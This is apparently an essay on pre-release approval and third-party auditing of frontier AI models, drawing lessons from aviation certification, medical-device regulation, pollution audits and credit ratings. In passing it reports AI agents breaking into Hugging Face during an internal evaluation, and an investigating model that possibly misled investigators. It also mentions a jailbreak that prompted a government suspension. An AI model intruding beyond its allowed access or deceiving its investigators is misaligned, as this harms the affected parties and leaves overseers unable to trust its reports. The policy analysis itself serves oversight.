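The developer must also know what evidence to provide, such as the results of specified tests, a description of the safeguards and access to the finished model. If that evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In May, METR found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate, even though it agreed that the risk was very low. Under an approval scheme, that case would have succeeded only if the agency had to prove danger.

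Examiners often have a deadline, and the consequence of missing it can matter more than its length. The American drug law of 1938, which followed the sulfanilamide disaster, let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In September 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing it, thought the evidence was poor and repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She was still blocking the drug when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of children. If she had done nothing, thalidomide could have gone on sale. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug needed the agency's approval before it could be sold.

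A company denied approval needs a quick way to appeal. Winning in court after two years is worth very little if rivals will overtake the model in six months. The law must also specify which later changes require a new approval. Otherwise a developer could get approval for a cautious version and then loosen its filters.

### How an airliner gets its certificate

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposes modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new airliner designs in the United States. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers the design rather than any one aircraft. It agrees with the FAA on which rules apply, generally those in force on the date of application. If the design has a feature that the rules didn't anticipate, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

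The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. Some pass marks are specific. For example, everybody on board a large airliner must be able to get out within 90 seconds using no more than half the emergency exits. The manufacturer does the tests and submits the results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft before the agency decides whether to issue the certificate. The factory needs a separate production approval, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. An application for an airliner lasts five years, after which the manufacturer may have to meet newer rules.

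Regulators apply their strictest pass mark to failures that would destroy the aircraft, and usually want the chance of such a failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. To show this through flight tests alone, a manufacturer would need, by the formula used earlier for safeguard tests, about three billion hours (more than 340,000 years) of flying without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

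Nobody can do this calculation for a frontier model. The model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and two filters trained on similar data may well miss the same attack.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

Employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the FAA's checking. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the manufacturer pays them, but they make findings on the FAA's behalf. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The FAA delegates this work because it lacks the engineers that manufacturers have. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself.

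The 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this system. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two MAX aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so it could not check a reading against a second, independent sensor.

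In 2016, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found in 2021 that key certification engineers did not know, nor did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report contains more direct evidence about delegation. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

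Delegation was one cause of the crashes, along with bad maintenance and confusing cockpit warnings. But it meant the FAA relied on people who had more to lose by speaking up than by staying quiet.

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, including those that move the flight controls without the pilot's command. Before delegating certain safety findings, the FAA must check assumptions about how people will behave. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's new reporting lines made retaliation harder but still possible.

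An AI agency would face the same shortage of expertise, and would probably have to delegate some work to developers' staff. Delegation is safest for routine matters, such as repeating a familiar test. The FAA, for example, could have let Boeing check the seats and kept the review of the MCAS flight-control software for itself. Frontier AI has few such routine matters to delegate.

The MAX also shows the danger of approving a product as a small change to an old one. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and treated the MAX as an amendment to that design. This saves a lot of work when most of the design is the same, but it gives a manufacturer a reason to describe a new feature as an old one. AI developers already argue that a new model is similar enough to its predecessor for the same verdict to apply to both, and an agency would often hear this argument.

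However, AI developers release new models much faster than manufacturers certify new aircraft. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. A developer that releases four models a year would launch about 20 in that time. Aviation regulators can also learn from decades of accident reports, and airliners of one type stay in service long enough for their faults to become familiar, which is rarely true of AI models.

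### Europe's private gatekeepers

Europe uses private examiners for medical devices. A manufacturer of a device that carries more than minimal risk chooses a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to examine such devices. If the notified body is satisfied, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the European Union.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under this system. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, one of the organisations that grew out of Germany's boiler inspections. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone gel, but filled many implants with a cheaper industrial gel and hid the evidence before inspections. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business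 records or had the implants tested. The records might have shown that PIP bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010 after surgeons reported ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants. A British review found that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. PIP's founder went to prison. French and German courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland owed the women compensation. The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply.

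PIP had a genuine certificate, but it mostly sold a different product from the one certified. An AI developer could similarly submit one version of a model and serve another, though this should be easier to catch. An examiner can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved file and later check whether the developer's servers are running an identical copy. The examiner needs access to the servers to do this, preferably without giving warning, and the check won't reveal whether someone has switched off a filter.

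### Tighter rules, longer queues

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 addressed many of these weaknesses. Notified bodies had to reapply for designation and were assessed by teams that included experts from other countries. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. A lead auditor can't lead audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers also need more clinical evidence, and many older devices have to go through certification again.

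These rules made approval more meaningful but left fewer examiners to do more work. About 80 notified bodies had operated under the old rules. When the new ones took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 had been designated under them. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Officials feared that hospitals would run short of devices that had caused no trouble, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many devices to 2027 or 2028.

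AI has far fewer applicants, but they release new versions quickly, and very few examiners are competent to judge them. If a legislature made approval compulsory before there were enough examiners, it would soon have to choose between making developers wait and waiving the requirement, as the EU had to.

### Export controls as an improvised gate

The United States has already stopped access to a frontier model without an approval law. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, describes the export-control directive that the government issued against Anthropic's Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. The directive effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which may explain why an export directive could cut off domestic customers too.

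The directive came after another company found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. It did not follow a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe.

Sexton thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but received very different treatment, and asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Department of War. The question is fair, but the evidence doesn't settle it. In July, Congressman Ted Lieu cited recent White House clampdowns on both companies' models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*), so the treatment may have been less one-sided than the memo suggests.

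The government can therefore act quickly when it's worried, which may sometimes be right. But neither Anthropic nor its customers could have known beforehand what would trigger an order or what evidence would end it. People who object that an approval law would give officials too much power need to account for the power officials already use.

### Who could say no

The proposals of 2026 give very different people the power to stop a release.

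| Proposal | Who examines | Who can stop a release | If the examination is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An independent evaluator or a government agency | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The agency can treat a missing evaluation as a violation |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed private examiners | The government or the examiner, depending on the design | The memo sets no deadline |
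| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, by making recommendations the developer must adopt | The developer may release the model |
| OpenAI | CAISI | Nobody outside the developer | The developer may release the model |

Amodei wants third parties to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This resembles aircraft certification, but under the legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published alongside his essay, a developer would instead have an evaluator regularly review its risk reports, which would appear at least every six months. The proposal does not require the developer to get approval before each release.

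The agency would instead look for one of four violations: the developer did not complete the required reports or evaluation, the evaluator lacked independence or competence, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. If it found one, it could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these as options and suggests that legislators could start with something lighter.

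This is closer to a recall power than to an FAA certificate. One of the optional protections against overreach would also stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If a lenient evaluator passed a dangerous model, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unfit or had lacked time or access. The FAA, by contrast, can decide for itself that a design is unsafe.

Sexton proposes requiring an independent safety evaluation before each frontier model is released. A model that failed would stay off the market, but any decision to block it should be temporary and reversible where possible. Companies that defend critical infrastructure would get access first. The memo leaves open whether CAISI or licensed IVOs should conduct the evaluations. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but it has a budget of only $15 million and answers to an administration that might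 abuse the power. IVOs could be faster and less exposed to politics, but they might approve models too readily because the companies pay them.

Sexton points out that the FRONTIER Act, despite its emergency powers, does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should reach the public.

Congressman Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill, the American AI Security Act, with Mike Lawler on November 10. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would give the NSA access to covered models and to information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before releasing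 a model. Substantial changes to a model would require a new review.

Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations are useful to developers but that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks, but it is less clear that it's the right body to judge biological risks, or that the public would learn much from its reviews. The bill's list of abilities also omits loss of control, the danger that led many people to call for stronger rules after the Hugging Face break-in.

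Senate negotiators were discussing another version in September. Their draft would have let the federal government block models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### A mandatory test that can't block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

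The plan is still stronger than CAISI's current voluntary tests, whose results the public rarely sees. Publishing results could embarrass a developer that ignored a serious warning. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to avoid frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that released a model without one would still have trouble getting agencies to use it.

The plan does not require approval before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the plan from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) describes it as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Khan thinks that would work for most of what the plan covers, but not for catastrophes, because neither publication nor a later lawsuit can undo one.

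Khan also objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI can complete three reviews a month and five developers submit models in the same month. Under OpenAI's plan, two models would go on sale unexamined. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal, both would wait another month. Khan suggests a time-limited extension as a compromise. In this example, the 30 extra days in Gottheimer's bill would be enough to examine all five models if few new applications arrived. Once the extension ends, Gottheimer's bill, like OpenAI's plan, lets developers go ahead without a completed review.

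A developer could exploit either version by submitting a model when the queue was long or by answering questions slowly. The review period should therefore start only when the application is complete, and pause while the examiner waits for the developer. Kelsey had to improvise a similar arrangement in 1960.

If an agency's silence always meant no, the agency could block a model by never acting on the application, and would never have to defend a refusal in court. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the developer ask a judge to order a decision, while keeping the model off the market until the agency made one.

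### What does a month's delay cost?

Delay is the most obvious cost of an approval rule. Suppose a 30-day review costs society $500 million in benefits that arrive late. One model in 50 would do $50 billion of damage if released as it stood, and the reviewers would catch half of those. The average review would then prevent

1/50 × 1/2 × $50 billion = $500 million

of damage, so it would only just be worth doing. If one model in 500 were that dangerous, the review would cost ten times what it saved. Mistakes in the other direction matter too. If the reviewers wrongly held back one safe model in 20 for a further six months, at the same monthly cost, that would add about $150 million to the cost of the average review.

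Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why requiring approval before release makes more sense for a few unusually capable models than for every update. The case for approval is also much stronger for downloadable models. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as the Fable 5 episode showed, but once it publishes a model's files for anyone to download, no agency can get all the copies back.

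### Approval without an agreed pass mark

An agency can't fairly refuse a model for failing a standard that doesn't exist. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and that even the methods for testing cyber and biological abilities aren't settled.

The FAA faces a similar difficulty when an aircraft has a new feature, and it can write requirements for that feature, called special conditions, while it examines the product. But FAA engineers usually understand the physics behind the feature, whereas an AI agency might be guessing. The AI agency could more easily defend refusing a model for a narrow reason, such as testers having found a repeatable way to get working instructions for a weapon, because it wouldn't need an exact risk estimate. It would need one to declare the model safe, which it probably shouldn't try to do.

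China has shown that a regulator can set numerical pass marks if it measures something simple enough. Many public chatbots there must go through a government filing process before launch. Under technical rules from 2024, providers must test a chatbot on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. Much of this testing concerns political content, so a chatbot could pass easily and still help a skilled attacker. An American agency in a hurry for clear numbers could also choose tests that miss serious risks.

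### Would a gate protect the companies already inside?

When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can pay for an application and withstand a delay that would bankrupt a small one. A $5 million review would be a negligible expense for a developer with $40 billion in revenue, but a start-up with its first powerful model and three months of cash might not survive a two-month wait.

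Anthropic would exempt any developer with at most $500 million in annual AI revenue and at most $1 billion in annual AI research and development spending. This protects small companies, but it would also exempt one that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Khan compares approval requirements to a tollbooth that start-ups reach when they enter the frontier tier. Publicly funding a company's first review and requiring the agency to take applications in order would reduce the burden, but neither would help a company whose investors were unwilling to wait.

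Favouritism is a separate problem, and the Fable 5 episode makes it hard to dismiss. Anthropic wants an agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and wants developers who object to get fast court review. These protections are sensible, but judges often defer to the government on national security. Unequal treatment would be easier to spot if the agency published its reasons for every refusal.

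### What a release check misses

Some dangers appear only after approval. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford University says that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough". He wants developers to report harmful incidents afterwards. Reporting helps only if someone acts on it. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed about three months after the estimate.

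Other harm can happen before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, so a rule about sales to the public would not have stopped them. A thief could also steal a model while its developer waited for approval. A long review might increase the risk from internal use, because the developer could spend those months using the model for its own research while outsiders knew little about it.

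Gottheimer's bill would do little about developers' internal use of new models, since its reviews come before release. OpenAI proposes periodic outside assessments that cover highly capable internal systems. Anthropic proposes requiring developers to include internal models in their risk reports if those models are substantially riskier than the ones they offer to customers. Officials would learn more under either proposal, but neither would require developers to get permission before using a new model internally.

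Aviation has an earlier check, the experimental certificate. A manufacturer needs one before it can fly a new prototype, and the FAA limits where the aircraft may fly and who may be on board. An AI agency could similarly let a developer run a new model only on isolated computers until it had shown that its monitoring worked. The agency would have much more trouble enforcing this than the FAA does, because a developer could run a model without anyone outside the company noticing.

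## Who pays the examiner

In most industries with private examiners, the examined company chooses and pays the examiner. Websites did this with TRUSTe, and the implant maker PIP did it with TÜV Rheinland. In AI this arrangement is called developer-pays. It costs the public nothing and is easy to set up, but it gives the examiner a reason to be lenient.

### The price of a harsh verdict

Suppose an examiner earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five years, for a total of $10 million in fees. If a harsh verdict raises the chance that the developer will dismiss the examiner by 40 percentage points, it costs the examiner $4 million in expected fees. If a false pass is discovered only one time in ten, the penalty for it must exceed $40 million to outweigh that loss.

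This is less alarming than it looks because fees aren't all profit. If the examiner keeps a quarter of its fees after paying for staff and computing, being harsh reduces its expected profit by only $1 million, and a penalty above $10 million is enough. But other developers may also hear about the verdict. If two more clients paying the same fees each became 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected loss in fees would rise from $4 million to $6 million.

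A $40 million penalty may also be impossible to collect. An examiner with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 40%. Revoking its licence works better if it has many clients. With five clients like this one, the licence is worth $50 million in fees, and a one in ten chance of losing it outweighs the $4 million. Three clients wouldn't be enough, and frontier AI has few developers. Illinois's rule that fees can't depend on the result wouldn't change these figures, because the examiner gets this year's fee either way and is worried about losing next year's.

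Even a very large firm can give in to one client. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. The firm had far more to lose than to gain, and it collapsed in 2002. But Enron was by far the lead audit partner's most important client. The calculation should therefore cover the people who write the verdict as well as their employer.

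### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that what examiners report depends on who chooses and pays them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. The factory chooses and pays the firm, which visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator.

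A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any firm that filed false reports. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of factory. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

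In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

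Under the old system, auditors reported about 84% of readings as within the legal limit, while re-checks showed that only about 56% were. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

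Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal if the factory was in the new system. The improvement therefore came from changing the incentives, not simply from finding more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because there were too few factories to test each change separately and those in the new system got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a flat fee from a central fund wouldn't stop them from looking for a lenient one, and re-checks alone would do little to deter leniency in an auditor who wanted repeat business. At the old price, randomly assigned auditors couldn't have covered the cost of the measurements. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second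 year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that accuracy pay helped. But the researchers introduced it for all the auditors in the new system at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

AI proposals often rely on rotating auditors or threatening to withdraw their licences. Gujarat had both rules, and nearly three in ten readings were still false. Paying and assigning auditors centrally looks more promising, though the re-checks would be hard to copy for AI. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but a second AI examiner would need the same version of the model, the same access and perhaps months of work, and two competent teams could honestly disagree about what they found.

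### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Moody's began charging the borrowers, called issuers, for ratings in 1970. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, then switched to charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to compare how the two agencies rated the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

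While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. This saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

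Gujarat changed several things at once, but here the main change was who paid. The study doesn't prove that the new ratings were wrong, because it compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, not with later defaults. A conflict of interest seems more likely than S&P having been too strict before, which wouldn't easily explain why only the more profitable or more eager customers got better ratings. The effect was modest, though, and a slightly generous rating can still be useful. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that letting issuers pay gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that higher-rated debt still defaulted less often during the financial crisis of 2008–09.

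Charging the people who rely on a verdict also has a drawback, because they can pass it on to others who haven't paid. One common explanation for credit rating agencies' switch to charging issuers is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings this way. Buyers of AI could do the same with a leaked audit report.

Some users also want a favourable verdict. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Regulations make some investors hold extra capital against low-rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them pursue higher returns while holding less capital. A hospital allowed to use only certified AI models might similarly want its favourite model to pass, even if the hospital was paying the examiner.

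### Competing to pass cars

In New York State, private garages carry out the required emissions tests at a price set by the state. They can't attract customers by charging less, so one way to compete is to pass more cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzes 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and those who left took their repair business elsewhere.

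Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.07 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so garages passed roughly one more of every hundred cars that should have failed. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city or university, did not become more lenient when competitors were nearby. The effect nearly disappeared for newer cars, whose tests were harder to manipulate. Both findings suggest that garages were passing bad cars to keep customers.

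The effect is small, but a study of Chile suggests this is because most New York garages already faced plenty of competition. The Chilean government decides how many firms may test cars in each area, and about half the areas had only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, a working paper by Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), covers more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When a new firm entered, the chance that a vehicle passed the full inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points, with the largest increase where there had been only one firm. Pass rates for the emissions part rose from 90% to about 95%, halving the failure rate, and nearby monitoring stations recorded about 20% more air pollution.

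A fixed price therefore isn't enough if the customer can still choose the examiner. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single firm, or assigning drivers to stations. A single examiner for frontier AI would also prevent developers from shopping around, but any blind spot in its methods would affect every model. Lizzeri's monopoly certifier also had an incentive to reveal very little. Assigning each developer to one of several examiners would avoid some of these problems and still keep developers from choosing their own.

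### How AI examiners get their money

METR avoids the fee problem because it takes no money from AI companies. It now also refuses donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. METR's head, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from such employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

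In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, so this would pay for about 70 audits at most. METR's supporters include large foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

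Donors can also have stakes in the companies an examiner evaluates. METR lists Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of funding. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded that fund and provides much of its money, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. These investments don't show that a donor has influenced any METR report, but METR would be easier to defend if it avoided such donors.

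METR also accepts large amounts of free use of developers' models. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), citing TIME, reported that the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The investigators used the credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. OpenAI was therefore supplying and paying for the main research tool in an investigation of itself.

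The money is the easier problem to fix. The credits were worth less than 0.6% of the $71 million, so METR could have bought them itself, though its total use of free credits may be much larger. Paying would not have made GPT-5.6 Sol more trustworthy. To avoid relying on it, the investigators would have needed another company's model, and OpenAI might not have wanted that model to read its confidential records.

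Other examiners take developers' money. Brundage and colleagues say that AI assessment organisations generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier companies. Anthropic, for example, will pay for the work of Faculty's embedded evaluators. Contracts like this may produce good work, but the examiner has to weigh the risk of losing a client, which METR mostly avoids.

Charities are also paying for work that supports the enforcement of public law. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. The tests are for a consortium working with the EU AI Office, which Founders Pledge says lacks the capacity to enforce the relevant standards itself. Organizations funded by donations can also depend on a single donor. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, lists a $22.7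 million contribution from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 on its *Support Us* page.

Government examiners' budgets vary widely. CAISI had $15 million, according to Sexton's Third Way memo, while the UK AI Security Institute reported £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. METR's new funding commitments total nearly five times CAISI's budget, although METR may spend them over several years.

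### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to having developers pay their examiners, but they don't recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The options are easier to compare if who pays the examiner and who chooses the examiner are treated as separate questions.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | What can go wrong |
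|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | The developer | The developer | Lenient examiners get more repeat business |
| Buyer-pays | Customers | Customers | Customers share reports without paying, or want a pass themselves |
| Pooled industry fund | Developers, voluntarily | The fund's managers | Developers leave the fund or control its managers |
| Levy | Developers, by law | The state or an independent body | Developers lobby over the rate, or the state spends the money elsewhere |
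| Agency fees | The applicant | Nobody, since the agency does the work | The agency comes to depend on the industry as a whole |
| Taxes | The public | The government | Politicians cut the budget or interfere |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Usually the examiner and the developer, by agreement | Donors lose interest or have stakes in developers |
| Insurers | Insurers, through premiums | Insurers | Insurers neglect losses above the policy limit |
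| State assignment | The developer, at a set fee, or a levy | The state | Examiners do the minimum, or officials play favourites |

A pooled fund can weaken the link between one verdict and one examiner's income. Suppose five developers each put $2 million a year into a fund that supports five examiners equally. A developer that receives a harsh verdict is again 40 percentage points more likely to leave, taking five years of payments with it. The expected loss to the fund is still $4 million, but each examiner loses only $800,000. With a one in ten chance of detection, a penalty above $8 million would outweigh that loss, compared with $40 million without the fund. This works only if the fund's managers are independent, because managers appointed by the developers can choose lenient examiners for everyone.

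A levy prevents developers from leaving. If the state assigned examiners to six developers at $2 million each, and paid another team to repeat a fifth of the work, the total would be about $14.4 million a year, less than 0.015% of a combined revenue of $100 billion. But a levy based on revenue would miss the same low-revenue laboratories that the FRONTIER Act's thresholds miss, so legislators might prefer to base it on computing power.

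American drug companies have paid for government reviews of their products since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In the 2026 fiscal year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. The company can't take its application to a competing agency, and it generally owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the FDA loses very little money by refusing one drug.

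The fees now cover about two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines, and typical review times fell from around two years to around one during the 1990s. But Congress has to renew the programme every five years, after the FDA has negotiated the terms with the industry. This gives drug companies influence as a group that a single company lacks.

The deadlines may also have affected safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. An AI agency could charge similar fees. Ten reviews a year at $1.5 million each would double CAISI's budget. Letting the agency keep the fees when it needs more time would be safer.

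Tax funding would make CAISI independent of the industry's money, but not of the administration that has reportedly told it to stop publishing. Insurers would want an accurate verdict on the risk of ordinary losses, but would care much less about accuracy on catastrophic losses above the policy limit.

California's November report suggests that officials might assign examiners to developers, which is closer to the Gujarat system than anything in the Illinois act. Random assignment would be harder with frontier AI because there are few examiners, and a biosecurity specialist can't do a cyber evaluation. The state could still limit each assignment to qualified examiners and set the fee in advance. It would also need to check their work, since an examiner who gets the same fee for a careless report as for a careful one has little financial reason to be thorough.

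The same report suggests a surcharge on audit fees to pay for public computing. If there were six audits a year at $2 million each, a 10% surcharge would raise $1.2 million a year, three times the value of the credits used in the Hugging Face investigation. Examiners could then read sensitive records by running openly available models on public machines, without using the tools of the developer under investigation.

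### Depending on access

An examiner that takes no money from a developer can still be afraid of upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues warn that examiners who need a good relationship with a developer to see its next model may avoid findings that would put that relationship at risk. A nonprofit with $71 million can pay for computing and staff, but it still depends on the developer for unreleased models, unfiltered versions and internal records.

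METR has recognised the problem for years. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* called for formal arrangements and access commitments for outside evaluators, and said METR did not yet have any. Barnes also wrote that several laboratories gave METR free research access even when it wasn't evaluating their models. A dispute over one report could therefore disrupt much of METR's other work.

An examiner may depend on a developer for its fee, for access, for both or for neither. Under the Illinois act, an auditor will depend on the developer for its fee but will have a legal right to the documents. METR takes no fee from Anthropic but depends on it for access, while Faculty depends on Anthropic for both. Experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model should depend on the developer for neither, because the Commission can compel access. Taxpayers fund CAISI, but its agreements with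 developers are voluntary, so a larger budget wouldn't stop a developer from leaving.

Some evidence suggests that examiners can resist this pressure. METR rejected Anthropic's argument in May 2026, and Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in October. But Anthropic is only one company, and it had publicly committed to outside scrutiny. An examiner who softened a finding to keep its access would probably leave no public record of doing so.

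A contract could reduce the pressure without a new law. It could require a developer to publish its reasons and give a year's notice before ending an examiner's access. An examiner that released a harsh report in January could then keep working until the following January, and would probably see several more models. The developer could still cooperate less, for example by answering questions slowly, so the contract should also let the examiner report delays publicly. A legal right of access would be stronger, since the developer couldn't wait for the contract to run out.

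## Staffing the examiners and checking their work

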